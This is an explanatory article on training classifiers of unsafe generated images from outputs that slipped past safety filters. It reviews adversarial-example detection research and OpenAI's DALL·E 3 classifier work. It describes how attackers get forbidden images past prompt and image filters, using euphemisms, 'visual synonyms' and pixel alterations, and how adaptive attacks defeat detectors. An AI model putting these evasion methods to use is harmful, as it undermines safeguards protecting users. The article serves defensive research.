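# Training Detectors of Unsafe Generated Images on Images That Got Past a Safety Filter

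## How images that get past a filter become training data

A text-to-image generator turns a written description, called a prompt, into a picture. Companies that offer these generators to the public add safeguards to block unsafe images, such as pornography, gore and hate symbols, but the safeguards miss some. People who want such images look for ways past the safeguards, as do researchers who want to improve them. A developer can label the resulting images "unsafe" and add them to the training set for a classifier, so that it recognises more images of the same kind. The main open question about this method is whether the classifier learns to recognise harmful content or only traces of the attack that produced its training examples.

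A *detector* is a classifier that decides whether a finished or partly generated image is unsafe. A *filter* is the safeguard already in place, on the prompt or on the image. An *attack* is a method of making a generator deliver an image that its filter should have stopped, and a *bypassed output* is an unsafe image that the filter let through. Detectors and filters are often the same sort of program and differ mostly in timing, since a detector that works well can become the next filter.

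### The guarded generator

*JailbreakDiffBench* (Jin, Weng and colleagues), a benchmark of attacks on image generators and defences against them, describes a guarded generator as a prompt filter, an image generator and an image filter in sequence. The prompt filter checks the text and returns 1 to let it through or 0 to block it. The generator produces a picture only if the prompt filter returns 1. The image filter then checks the picture and also returns 1 or 0. The user receives the picture only if both filters return 1.

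Between the two filters is a diffusion model, a type of model that Gu (2024) explains in *A Survey on Responsible Generative AI*. During training, the developer adds random noise to ordinary images step by step, and a network learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, the model starts from noise and removes what the network predicts over a set number of steps, with the prompt steering each prediction. A bland prompt can still produce an image that the developer would forbid, and a lurid one can produce a harmless blur, so the second filter checks the image itself.

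Developers can also alter the model so that it no longer generates certain things. Jin and colleagues note that this may leave some harmful content or lower image quality. In their three-part scheme, an altered model would count as a different generator.

### When an attack has succeeded

In Jin and colleagues' definition, an attack rewrites a forbidden request into a disguised prompt. They count it as successful when these conditions hold:

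1. The disguised prompt passes the prompt filter.
2. The resulting image passes the image filter.
3. A judge, meaning the person or model whose verdict supplies the label "unsafe", finds the image harmful.
4. The image matches the original, undisguised request.

The paper's list also requires that the generator actually produce prohibited content. Only a judge can establish that, so in practice the third condition stands in for it. Much of the trouble with the labels comes from the difference between being harmful and being judged harmful. The fourth condition also requires someone to decide how high the matching score, which runs from 0 to 1, must be to count as a match.

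The *attack success rate* is the share of attempts that deliver an image that a stated judge considers unsafe. Jin and colleagues also report the bypass rate, which is the share of prompts that get past both filters, whether or not the image is unsafe. For some attacks, the bypass rate is many times higher than the attack success rate.

An image has to pass the same test before a developer uses it as a *positive*, a training example labeled "unsafe", on the ground that it got past the filter. If either filter stopped the image, the present safeguards already handle that case. If the judge did not find it harmful, there is no basis for the label. Whether the image matches the request matters because some datasets sort their positives into categories such as violence, nudity and hate, and where the category comes from the request, a mismatched image gets the wrong category. A mismatch does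 less damage to a detector that only answers "safe" or "unsafe", since an image can be harmful without being what the attacker asked for.

### The training loop

The developer runs attacks against a guarded generator, or gathers the results of other people's attacks, and keeps the images that get past the filters. The judge then reviews these images, and the developer labels the ones it finds harmful. *SafeVision* (2025), which presents an image-safety classifier, describes a similar process at scale. Its developers trained a first classifier on ten categories of unsafe image and ran it over LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images. They then had four vision-language models (models that answer questions about pictures) check each candidate, and kept an image only if all four agreed that it belonged to its category. Images collected through attacks need the same kind of check, although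 SafeVision applied it to web images.

A detector trained only on positives could fit them perfectly by labeling every image "unsafe". The developer therefore adds *negatives*, which are examples labeled "safe". The most useful are *matched negatives*, harmless images produced by the same process as the positives, so that the detector cannot infer the label from how an image was made.

Now comes the training proper. For each image the detector returns a score *s* between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the detector to reduce the average, over all examples, of

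−[ *y* log *s* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *s*) ]

where *y* is 1 for a positive and 0 for a negative. The formula punishes confident mistakes: for a negative, a score of 0.6 costs 0.92 and a score of 0.99 costs 4.6. But it measures mistakes against the label and never against the picture. If a harmless image carries the label "unsafe", the detector pays for getting it right.

Last, the developer chooses a threshold, the score above which an image counts as unsafe. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) trains a classifier with the same formula, but the classifier reads prompts instead of images, and 1 stands for benign. A threshold then separates the benign prompts, which go straight to the generator, from the rest, which go to a routine that cleans up the unsafe regions of the picture. Once a new detector is in use as a filter, attackers look for what it misses, and the developer can repeat the process.

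Bypassed outputs are worth the trouble of collecting because they are errors the current filter makes. If a filter stops nine in ten harmful images, it already catches about nine tenths of any random sample a developer might train on, whereas bypassed outputs all come from the remaining tenth. But each image is collected because a particular filter missed it under a particular attack, and a different generator with a different filter may let through different kinds of images.

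### Disguised prompts and altered pixels

What a detector can learn from bypassed outputs depends a good deal on where the attack did its work.

A prompt-side attack changes only the words, for example by using a euphemism or a string of nonsense syllables. JailbreakDiffBench defines an attack as a function from one prompt to another, so its definition covers only attacks of this kind. The generator then draws the image in its usual way. The picture may look like any other unsafe picture from the same generator, and nothing in it shows how the prompt was worded. If the system also has an image filter, however, the pictures that get through are selected for being hard for that filter to detect, perhaps because they are stylised, dark or only partly explicit.

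A pixel-side attack changes the image itself, for instance with faint alterations that a person would hardly notice and that push the filter's score to the safe side. Those alterations can still be there when the image reaches the training set. They are *attack residue*, a trace that the attack leaves in an image and that is not itself harmful content. (The field's usual vocabulary is little help in keeping the two sorts apart. Gu lists adversarial attacks and jailbreak attacks on image generators under separate headings, while Jin and colleagues call the product of a jailbreak an adversarial prompt.)

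If every positive carries residue and no negative does, a detector could score perfectly without learning anything about violence or nudity. This is *label leakage*, in which a feature unrelated to harm reveals the label in both the training and test data. Features other than residue can also leak the label. If all the positives come from a generator and all the negatives are photographs, the detector can rely on telling generated images from photographs, even if the attack was prompt-side.

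A detector that recognizes the residue of an attack still has some value, because it will catch that attack for as long as people use it. But it will also let through a plainly harmful image that has no residue, and flag a holiday photo altered in the same way.

### How many of the labels are right

The positives that this process yields are not a random sample of harmful images. They are draws from

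p( *x* | filter passes *x*, judge calls *x* harmful ),

the distribution of images *x* given that the filter let *x* through and the judge called it harmful. Actual harm appears nowhere in the expression. How many of the positives really are harmful depends on how common harmful images were to begin with, and on how often the filter and the judge err.

In an invented example, a generator makes 10,000 images, of which 5% are harmful. The filter stops 90% of the harmful images and 1% of the safe ones, and the judge flags the same percentages of the harmful and safe images it checks. Their errors are independent, so a harmful image that gets past the filter is no more likely than any other to get past the judge. The table tracks the images through both steps, for this batch and for one in which half the images are harmful.

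| Invented example | Generated | Past the filter | Past the filter, and harmful according to the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% harmful: harmful images | 500 | 50 | 45 |
| 5% harmful: safe images | 9,500 | 9,405 | about 94 |
| 50% harmful: harmful images | 5,000 | 500 | 450 |
| 50% harmful: safe images | 5,000 | 4,950 | about 50 |

In the first batch, about 45 harmful images and 94 safe ones are labeled "bypassed". Two thirds of these labels are wrong, even though neither the filter nor the judge is bad. If the judge had been run on all 10,000 images without the filter, it would have flagged 450 harmful images and 95 safe ones, and 83% of the labels would have been right. The filter removed nine tenths of the harmful images and almost none of the safe ones, so the judge's false positives now outnumber its true positives. A better filter makes the labels less accurate. If it stopped 99% of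 the harmful images, fewer than one label in twenty would be right.

In the second batch, about 90% of the labels are right. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a label is right are the product of three ratios: harmful to safe images at the start, the filter's pass rate for harmful images to its pass rate for safe ones, and the judge's flag rate for harmful images to its flag rate for safe ones. In the first batch, the odds are 1/19 × 0.10/0.99 × 0.90/0.01, or about 0.48, which is roughly one right label for every two wrong ones. In the second batch, the first ratio is 1, which raises the odds to about 9.

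The invented judge is, if anything, too accurate. In Jin and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which reads both text and images, caught 86% of the harmful generated images and wrongly flagged 2.9% of the safe ones. At those rates, a judge would correctly flag 43 harmful images in the first batch and wrongly flag 273 safe ones.

Harmful images are rare in ordinary traffic, so a developer who looks for bypassed outputs there should expect most of the labels to be wrong. Attacks produce harmful images more often. In one of Jin and colleagues' tests, 57% of an attack's prompts got past both filters, and 8.25% also gave an image that GPT-4o judged harmful. Human annotators confirmed nearly all of these, putting the rate at 8%. A different attack on another generator succeeded only 1.75% of the time by GPT-4o's verdict and 1.25% by the annotators'. A smaller share of confirmed verdicts would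 be expected when real successes are rarer, but with 400 prompts the difference is only seven images against five.

The choice of judge can matter even more than the source. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of how training data drives unsafe generation, used four safety classifiers to label the same 7.94 million training images. LlavaGuard labelled 1.21% of them unsafe, ShieldGemma 1.72%, the Stable Diffusion safety checker 2.43% and LlamaGuard-3 12.76%. If LlavaGuard is the filter and the other three are used as judges, 7.85 million images pass the filter. ShieldGemma flags 1.2% of those as unsafe (roughly 94,000 images), the Stable Diffusion checker 2.1% (roughly 165,000) and LlamaGuard-3 12.5% (roughly 980,000).

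Human labels only partly settle whether an image is unsafe. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two annotators independently labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe. They agreed well but not perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.786, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance) and discussed the images they disagreed on. Three automatic checkers then matched the human labels on 59.0%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the images. These rates combine missed unsafe images with false alarms, so they cannot be used directly in the calculation above, where false alarms matter most.

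Several judges are better than one if they err independently. If four judges, each as good as the hypothetical one, all had to agree that an image was harmful, they would keep about 33 of the 50 harmful images that got past the filter in the first batch and almost none of the safe ones. But two of the four models in *SafeVision* are versions of the same model, InternVL2.5, so their mistakes are probably related.

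The filter and the judge can also share blind spots. If the same program with the same threshold serves as both, no images are identified as having bypassed the filter, because the judge clears everything the filter let through. If their blind spots overlap only partly, the collection still misses the harmful images that neither recognises, which would probably have been the most useful for training a new detector.

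### Measuring a detector

The judge's 90% is a *true positive rate*, the share of unsafe images that a detector flags, and its 1% is a *false positive rate*, the share of safe images that it wrongly flags. Both rates rise as the developer lowers the threshold. The AUC (area under the curve that plots one rate against the other) does not depend on a threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. A detector can have a high AUC on new images and still do badly on them in use, because the threshold that suited the old images may be wrong for the new ones.

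*Distribution shift* is a difference between the images a detector was trained on and the images it is used on. A new generator or a new attack causes one. To test how a detector handles a new attack, a researcher needs a *held-out attack*, whose outputs were not used in training or in setting the threshold. Setting aside a random tenth of the collection is not enough, because those images come from the same attacks as the rest. If the detector can use residue to predict the labels in training, it can do the same in the test.

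### Images that nobody may make

For child sexual abuse material, this loop cannot start because the law forbids making the positive examples. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) states that creating, possessing or distributing such images, including AI-generated ones, is illegal in the UK. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* explains that developers therefore cannot test directly whether their models produce it, and that most companies have had to rely on "indirect and imperfect methods". The Act lets the Secretary of State permit chosen organisations to carry out testing, once regulations are in place. The Home Office's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), written while the Act was still a bill, defines that testing as investigating whether a technology can create prohibited material, or whether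 someone has made or adapted it to do so. The definition does not include training a detector on the results. The memorandum also covers extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, where companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" in testing what their models can produce.

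## Early detectors trained on adversarial images, 2016 to 2017

Researchers working on adversarial images already faced attack residue and poor performance on new attacks in 2016 and 2017, before text-to-image generators were in wide use. An *adversarial image* is an ordinary picture with small pixel changes that make a classifier err. For example, the classifier labels a picture "joystick" when a person still sees a bee. Random noise fools classifiers far less often, even when it changes the pixels by much more.

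Adversarial images are simpler to study than unsafe generated ones. Each is an altered copy of an original, so researchers can measure how much the two differ. A bee with altered pixels is still a bee, so the label does not require a judge. The picture itself is harmless, and the attack consists only of the alteration. An unsafe generated image usually has no original, and its label depends on a judge. After a prompt-side attack, its pixels are also unaltered. The two kinds overlap in pixel-side attacks.

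### Training images that gave away the answer

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, wanted a classifier that adversarial images could not fool. They used adversarial training, which adds altered images, with their correct labels, to the training set. They trained the classifier Inception v3 on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. In each batch of 32 photographs, they replaced 16 with altered copies, newly computed against the current state of the network. They changed each pixel by at most ε, on a scale from 0 to 255, and drew ε at random up to 16, because a network trained at one fixed ε became robust only to that value. They tested on 50,000 other photographs.

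One of their attacks, the fast gradient sign method, works in a single step. It computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the network's error on the correct label, and shifts the pixels accordingly. The correct label is therefore an ingredient of the altered image. A variant pushes the image towards the class that the network considers least likely, and never uses the correct label. Kurakin and colleagues trained one network on each kind of image and tested it on the same kind:

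| One-step attack in training and testing | Unaltered images | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the correct label | 76.6% | 86.2% | 87.6% | 88.7% | 87.0% |
| Uses the least likely class | 77.3% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 73.4% | 72.0% |

The percentages are the shares of images that the network classified correctly. In the top row, the network did up to 12 points better on images altered to fool it than on untouched photographs. An attack that works should never help its target. Kurakin and colleagues called the effect *label leaking*, and explained it roughly like this:

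1. The attack takes the correct label, say "bee", and computes the pattern of small changes that most hurts that answer.
2. Because it takes only one step, the pattern is simple, and it depends on the label in a predictable way.
3. During training the network meets such patterns again and again beside the labels that produced them. Recognising the pattern lowers its error, so it learns to do that as well as to recognise bees.
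4. In the test, the researchers compute the changes from the correct labels of the test photographs, so the same clue is there again.

The test did not expose the problem because it applied the attack used in training to new photographs. In a dataset of unsafe images, the leaked label would be "unsafe" instead of "bee".

Kurakin and colleagues define a label as leaked if the network correctly classifies an image altered by an attack that used the correct label, but misclassifies the corresponding image altered by an attack that did not. They re-examined an earlier classifier of handwritten digits and found 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test images. The attack caused far more than 79 errors, which hid the effect.

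Their remedy was to keep the correct label out of the attack. For testing, they recommended replacing it with the class the network predicted as most likely. For training, they preferred the least likely class or a random one. After 90,000 training steps, they tested several networks on images altered with the correct label at ε = 16. The network trained with the least likely class got 72.2% right. Training with the most likely class also kept the correct label out of the attack, but that network got only 40.0%, hardly better than the 36.7% of a network with no adversarial training.

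A rival explanation is that the high scores partly reflect an attack that no longer works on the trained network. Na, Ko and Mukhopadhyay (2017), in *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding*, trained networks on CIFAR10, a set of small images in ten classes, and saw label leaking even when they had not used the correct labels to make the altered images. An alteration computed without the label cannot reveal it, so something else must have contributed. They found that after adversarial training, the direction that raises the network's error at the original image tended slightly to lower it once the image had been changed by roughly 1 to 3 pixel values. A one-step attack, which computes its direction only once, would then overshoot and make the image easier to classify.

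The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) attributes label leaking to overfitting on the narrow range of images that the one-step attack produces. It reports that label leaking does not occur in training with a well-known multi-step attack.

Kurakin and colleagues also found early signs that training against one attack may not protect against others. Training with the least likely class raised accuracy on one-step images at ε = 16 from 29.5% to 73.9%. Accuracy rose only from 0.7% to 1.5% on images from the multi-step version of the same attack, which has the same aim and limit on pixel changes but takes many small steps. On a multi-step attack that used the correct label, the network did slightly worse than one trained without adversarial images (23.2% against 25.9%). They also tried training on multi-step images and saw no benefit.

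### A detector of altered images

In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) trained a small second network to flag altered images. They first trained a classifier and froze it. Then they used an attack to make an altered copy of every training image, labelled the copies 1 and the originals 0, and trained the second network to tell them apart. This network reads the classifier's internal activations partway through and is trained to minimise cross-entropy, the same loss used to train a detector of unsafe images. The procedure is similar to training on images that got past a safety filter, because the positive examples are the products of an attack.

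Each positive example in this design is paired with the closest possible negative, the original image it was made from. The two differ only in the traces left by the attack, so those traces are all the network can learn to detect. Metzen and colleagues intended this, and their results show that a network readily learns to detect traces that people cannot see.

They measured accuracy on equal numbers of originals and altered copies, so guessing gives 50%. On CIFAR10, the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 91.3%. Their detector was right more than 80% of the time for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy to below 30%, and more than 90% of the time for every attack that reduced it to below 10%.

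They repeated the test on larger photographs from ten ImageNet classes, with 10,000 images for training and 500 for testing. Accuracy was at least 85% in every setting except a multi-step attack at the smallest of the three alteration sizes they tried, where the detector did no better than guessing. A detector trained on larger alterations from the same attack recognised these small ones with 78% accuracy, so they were detectable even though training on them directly had failed.

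Detectors trained on small alterations generally coped well with larger ones from the same attack, but detectors trained on large alterations often missed small ones. A developer who collects only the most obviously altered images from an attack may therefore end up with a detector that misses subtler ones.

### How far the detector carried to other attacks

Metzen and colleagues also trained a detector on each attack and tested it on all the others. The attacks were the one-step method, a multi-step method and DeepFool, which looks for a small change that carries the image across the nearest boundary between classes. The last two came in versions that measure the change by the largest shift in any one pixel ("max") or by the square root of the summed squares of all the shifts ("ℓ2"). These are the accuracies on the ten ImageNet classes, with the attack used in training on the left:

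| Trained on | One-step | Multi-step, max | Multi-step, ℓ2 | DeepFool, ℓ2 | DeepFool, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 89% | 84% | 66% | 61% | 80% |
| Multi-step, max | 88% | 87% | 74% | 66% | 83% |
| Multi-step, ℓ2 | 63% | 61% | 90% | 78% | 69% |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | 84% | 81% | 88% | 85% | 83% |
| DeepFool, max | 89% | 89% | 87% | 81% | 91% |

The test used 500 originals and 500 altered copies, so chance could explain differences of two or three points but not the large ones. A detector trained on the one-step attack did nearly as well on the multi-step attack with the same kind of limit, but its accuracy fell to 61% on one version of DeepFool. If a detector wrongly flagged 10% of the originals, it would catch 88% of the altered images at 89% accuracy and 32% at 61% accuracy.

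Metzen and colleagues concluded that a detector carries over best to similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones. The results on both datasets fit the claim about similar attacks, but the claim about strength is less well supported. On CIFAR10, detectors trained on the multi-step attack did well on the weaker one-step attack, and the reverse failed, as expected. But detectors trained on DeepFool, which was relatively strong on CIFAR10, did poorly on the other attacks there, although they did well on all of them on ImageNet. Metzen and colleagues connected the DeepFool detectors to a later layer of the CIFAR10 classifier than the other detectors, which may account for some of the difference.

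They suggested that transfer depends on whether different attacks consistently make similar alterations, out of the many possible. If two attacks leave similar traces, a detector trained on one will catch the other, even if the methods seem very different. Transfer also depends on which features the detector uses. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) trained several detectors on one simple attack and tested them on unseen attacks. One detected only close variants of the training attack, while the paper's proposed detector beat another by up to 19 percentage points.

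### Training against an attack that adapts

The attacks so far had not taken the detector into account. Metzen and colleagues next gave the attacker access to it, so that the attacker could alter each image to fool both the classifier and the detector. With some weightings of these two aims, the detector's accuracy fell almost to chance while the classifier was right less than 30% of the time.

They responded by including the attack in training. For each batch, they altered about half the images to attack the current detector, choosing at random how to balance fooling the classifier against fooling the detector. The positive examples therefore changed as the detector did. Training could have gone in cycles, with the detector losing its ability to catch earlier attacks as it learned to catch new ones, but it stabilized. The detector stayed above 70% accuracy at every balance they tested, with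 no pixel changed by more than 1.

That is a real gain over chance, but at 70% the true positive rate is only 40 points above the false positive rate. The test also used the same kind of attack as the training, not a held-out one. Attackers who knew of such detectors later defeated many of them, including ten in one study cited by NIST (2025), the US standards agency. *GraphRectify* (2026), a method for moving a detector from one classifier to another, therefore includes attacks on the classifier and detector together in its final tests.

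### What a robust detector would imply

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) gave a mathematical reason to doubt strong claims about detectors. He defined a detector as a classifier that may also reject an image. It is robust at distance ε on an original image if it classifies the original correctly and either rejects or correctly classifies every altered image within ε of it. Tramèr proved that a detector robust at ε can be turned into a classifier that never rejects and is just as robust at ε/2, even though rejecting an image seems easier than classifying it correctly.

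Suppose that the original is *x* and the classifier receives an altered image *z*, no more than ε/2 away from it. The construction works like this:

1. Run the detector on *z*. If it gives an answer, use that answer.
2. If it rejects *z*, search all images within ε/2 of *z* for one that it does not reject, and use its answer for that image.

The search must succeed, because *x* itself is within ε/2 of *z* and the detector does not reject it. The search may find a different image, *w*, but *w* is also within ε/2 of *z*, so it is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from *x*. The detector is robust at that distance and did not reject *w*, so its answer for *w* is right.

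The classifier is too slow to use because it has to search every nearby image, which is intractable for a neural network. Tramèr argues that its existence would still be surprising, because the construction needs no extra training data and the evidence he cites suggests that robust classifiers lack data more than computing power. His argument would be much weaker if someone found a way to make classifiers robust using vast computing power but no more data.

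He applied the result to 14 published detectors. For 12 of them, the reported figures implied a classifier far more robust than any yet built. One was reported to have 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR10 at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30% at that distance. Another was reported to withstand alterations larger than the average distance between a handwritten digit and the nearest image of a different digit. At that distance an attacker can turn one digit into another. Most of the 14 had been tested only against fixed attacks, and their developers had assumed that a detector that withstood those would withstand all attacks.

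Metzen and colleagues' detector was not among the 14, but it would have passed the check. Tramèr bounds the robust error by the sum of the detector's false positive rate, its miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error. At 70% accuracy the first two sum to 60%, and the classifier's error was 8.7%, so the implied robust accuracy is at least 31% for changes of half a pixel value. By 2021 classifiers had already reached 85% for changes of 2 pixel values. Passing the check means only that a claim would not require a breakthrough in robust classification, not that it is true. The theorem also does not rule out a detector that reliably catches a few known attacks, because it concerns the worst alteration within ε.

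The proof needs a measure of distance, an original image with a correct label, and an attacker who stays within ε of that original. Harmful content in general comes with none of these. A picture produced by a disguised prompt is not a slightly altered copy of a safe picture, and two images of the same violent act can differ in nearly every pixel. Tramèr leaves open even adversarial patches, where an attacker changes one region of a picture without limit, because the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the triangle inequality. The theorem therefore sets no limit on how well a detector can learn to recognise violence or nudity. It does apply to attacks that change a harmful image's pixels by a limited distance to get it past a filter. A developer who claims that a filter with a tampering check stops every such image within ε, without rejecting ordinary ones, is also claiming that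 a classifier of harm robust at ε/2 exists.

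## OpenAI's image classifiers, from DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT Images 2.5

OpenAI published the *DALL·E 3 System Card* in 2023, when it added the image generator DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT. A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model's risks and safeguards. This one is out of date as a guide to the product, but it is still useful because it explains how the company's first training labels for an image detector failed and gives figures for each repair. The cards for OpenAI's later generators, up to ChatGPT Images 2.5 in September 2026, cover a larger system and give much less detail about training.

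### A small classifier on top of CLIP

In DALL·E 3, ChatGPT refused some requests and rewrote others, text classifiers and blocklists checked the wording, and image classifiers checked the finished picture. Testers of early versions got forbidden pictures by a simple attack on the prompt, replacing forbidden words with harmless words for things that look similar. OpenAI calls these words "visual synonyms." Some innocent prompts also produced suggestive pictures, most noticeably of women.

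The detector that OpenAI describes in most detail looks for "racy" images, meaning those that could contain nudity or sexual content. The image encoder from CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions, turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a small model turns those numbers into a safety score. OpenAI froze the encoder and trained only the small model.

Training therefore takes little compute, but the small model can use only what the encoder preserves. If CLIP gives two pictures nearly the same numbers, they will get nearly the same score. CLIP learned from captions, and a caption for a crowded street scene may not mention an offensive detail in one corner. The same limit might stop the small model from learning to detect the faint traces an attack leaves in an image. OpenAI reports no test of this. An alteration aimed at CLIP, however, would be designed to change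 the numbers.

### Labels copied from prompts

Checking every training image by hand would have taken too long, so OpenAI began by running a text moderation service over users' prompts. It labeled each sampled image positive if the service flagged its prompt, and negative otherwise.

The shortcut relied on images closely matching their prompts, but prompts flagged as unsafe could still produce safe images. OpenAI found that the resulting wrong labels hurt the classifier. This is because the average loss in the training formula is lowest when the score for a kind of image equals the share of such images labelled "unsafe". With labels copied from prompts, that is the share whose *prompts* the moderation service flagged. If the service had flagged the prompts behind 40% of beach scenes, the loss would be lowest when beach scenes scored 0.4, even if none of them was racy.

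OpenAI mentions only this direction of error, but the opposite one, labelling an unsafe image "safe", is worse for anyone who wants to catch bypassed outputs. A prompt-side attack gets a disguised prompt past the moderation service, so an unsafe image that inherits the prompt's label is marked "safe". Suppose a generator produces 1,000 unsafe images, 100 of them from disguised prompts that the service passes. The copied labels are wrong for only 10% of the unsafe images, but that 10% includes every bypassed one. Training then penalises the detector for flagging the images that the prompt filter missed.

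### Relabelling with 1,024 checked images

To clean the labels, OpenAI used a Microsoft image-checking service that returns a yes-or-no verdict and a confidence score for how likely a picture is to be racy. OpenAI found the verdict unreliable but the score useful. It proceeded as follows:

1. It divided the images into racy and non-racy according to the old labels, and ranked each group by Microsoft's score.
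2. It drew 1,024 images uniformly from the rankings, and people checked them.
3. It used their verdicts to choose a score threshold, and relabelled the whole dataset with it.

This took little human time, since about a thousand judgments corrected a dataset that later supplied at least 200,000 images. But people only chose where to cut the ranking produced by Microsoft's service, and did not change the ranking itself. If the service gave low scores to painted nudes, for example, no threshold could label them correctly without also labelling many harmless pictures "unsafe". Because the labels still depended on that ranking, the detector was liable to repeat the service's mistakes.

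The sample size also limits the threshold's precision. A tenth of the ranking would contain about 100 of the checked images. If half of those were racy, the 95% margin of error on that share would be about 10 percentage points.

### Cut-and-paste images and their matched negatives

Some images were harmless except for a small offensive area, and the detector tended to miss them. OpenAI made training examples of this kind by pasting:

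1. It collected 100,000 racy and 100,000 non-racy images. To reduce labelling errors, it picked racy images that an already trained classifier scored high and non-racy ones that it scored low.
2. In each non-racy image, it chose a random region covering 20% of the area and filled it with another image, a racy one. The result was a positive.
3. It took a duplicate of the same non-racy image and filled the same region with a different non-racy image. The result was a matched negative.

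Without the negatives, every pasted image in this set would be unsafe, so a detector could learn to flag the sharp edges of the patch regardless of what was inside it. OpenAI gives this as its reason for adding the negatives: "the classifier could learn to recognize patterns instead of scrutinizing the content."

Within the pasted set, the negatives make the patch equally common on both sides:

P( patch | unsafe ) = P( patch | safe )

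By Bayes' theorem, the odds that an image is unsafe, once the detector has found a patch, are

[ P( unsafe ) / P( safe ) ] × [ P( patch | unsafe ) / P( patch | safe ) ].

When the two probabilities in the second bracket are equal, the bracket is 1 and the patch does not change the odds. The patch's position doesn't help tell the two images in a pair apart either, because both have the patch in the same place and differ only in its content.

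The equality may not hold across the full training set, which also contains images without patches. Suppose OpenAI added 100,000 pasted images to each side of a dataset with 100,000 ordinary positives and 300,000 ordinary negatives. Half the positives would then have a patch, but only a quarter of the negatives would, so a patch would double the odds of "unsafe". A developer can prevent this by adding pasted images in proportion to the size of each side.

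Matching the process also leaves differences in content unrelated to harm. A racy patch nearly always shows a person, whereas a patch from a random harmless picture might show a teapot. The detector could therefore lower its loss by learning to detect bare skin, or even just people. A closer match would use harmless patches that also show people, including people in swimwear. OpenAI had reason to worry about such shortcuts, because the filters that cleaned DALL·E 3's training data had removed a disproportionate number of pictures of women. OpenAI attributes this to sexualised images in public data and to biases that the filter may have learned.

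OpenAI included the attack's traces in both the unsafe and the safe images, so the two differed in content, whereas Metzen and colleagues' pairs differed only in the traces. A developer training on images that got past a filter can follow OpenAI's approach. If the attack altered the image's pixels, the matching negative example is a harmless image with the same kind of alteration. If the attack worked through the prompt, it is a harmless image from the same generator, made from a prompt in the same odd style.

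OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026), which describes the company's moderation model for text and images, reports the same idea applied to text. OpenAI wrote templates for insulting sentences and filled in the subject with either a demographic group, to make a hateful example, or a random object, to make a safe one. Both kinds of example use the same wording around the subject, so the insult alone does not determine the label. Adding 69,000 such examples to the training data of an earlier version of the model raised its average precision on hateful content (the share of flagged items that are hateful, averaged over thresholds) from 0.417 to 0.551.

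OpenAI does not report a run with only the positives in either case, so its figures for pasted images and for templates measure the combined gain from all the changes. The argument for matched negatives is sound, but how much they added is unknown.

### How much each step helped

OpenAI gives the AUC of successive versions on four test sets, here multiplied by 100. Each row adds one step to the row above.

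| Version of the racy-image classifier | eval1 | human | redteam2 | alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, with labels mainly from prompts | 88.9 | 84.1 | 98.4 | 63.7 |
| Tuned training settings | 92.5 | 92.5 | 99.3 | 73.9 |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 95.7 | 94.4 | 99.1 | 81.1 |
| More cleaned data | 95.7 | 93.9 | 98.8 | 82.6 |
| Cut-and-paste data | 95.6 | 94.6 | 98.8 | 85.1 |

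OpenAI does not define the test sets. "Alpha" presumably comes from its trial with early users, and "redteam2" from testers who were trying to get forbidden images. If so, the baseline was already almost perfect on the testers' images but only a little better than guessing on ordinary users' images. The testers may have produced blatant images, or the positives in "redteam2" may have come from the testers and the negatives from somewhere else, which would be label leakage. Without a description of the set, an AUC of 99 on red-team images is weak evidence that the classifier could handle attacks.

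A second table shows rates at a fixed threshold. Its last column converts OpenAI's percentages for "hard64", a set of 64 unsafe images, into numbers of images.

| Version | eval1: true positives | eval1: false positives | alpha: true positives | hard64: true positives | hard64: images caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.9% | 22.3% | 73.5% | 1.6% | 1 |
| Baseline with three crops | 88.9% | 22.3% | 77.6% | 3.1% | 2 |
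| Tuned training settings | 87.6% | 16.9% | 83.0% | 10.9% | 7 |
| Labels cleaned with Microsoft's service | 87.4% | 9.6% | 89.8% | 37.5% | 24 |
| More cleaned data | 88.2% | 10.6% | 92.5% | 48.4% | 31 |
| Cut-and-paste data | 88.1% | 10.4% | 92.5% | 64.1% | 41 |
| Cut-and-paste data with three crops | 88.1% | 10.4% | 93.9% | 78.1% | 50 |

The rise from 1 to 50 images on hard64 is too large to be luck, but with only 64 images the final rate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 67% to 87%. A lower threshold does not explain the rise either, because on eval1 the true positive rate barely changed and the false positive rate fell by more than half.

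New training data accounts for only 17 of the 49 extra images, with 7 coming from the additional cleaned images and 10 from the cut-and-paste set. Cleaning the labels accounts for another 17, tuning the training settings for 6, and a change in cropping, which involves no learning, for the remaining 9. The classifier had been scoring only a square from the middle of each picture, which leaves out nearly half of a picture almost twice as wide as it is high. OpenAI therefore scored three overlapping squares and kept the highest score.

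These contributions depend on the order of the steps. OpenAI's cropping step helped the baseline classifier catch one more image and the final classifier catch nine more, because seeing the edge of a picture helps a classifier only if it can recognise what is there.

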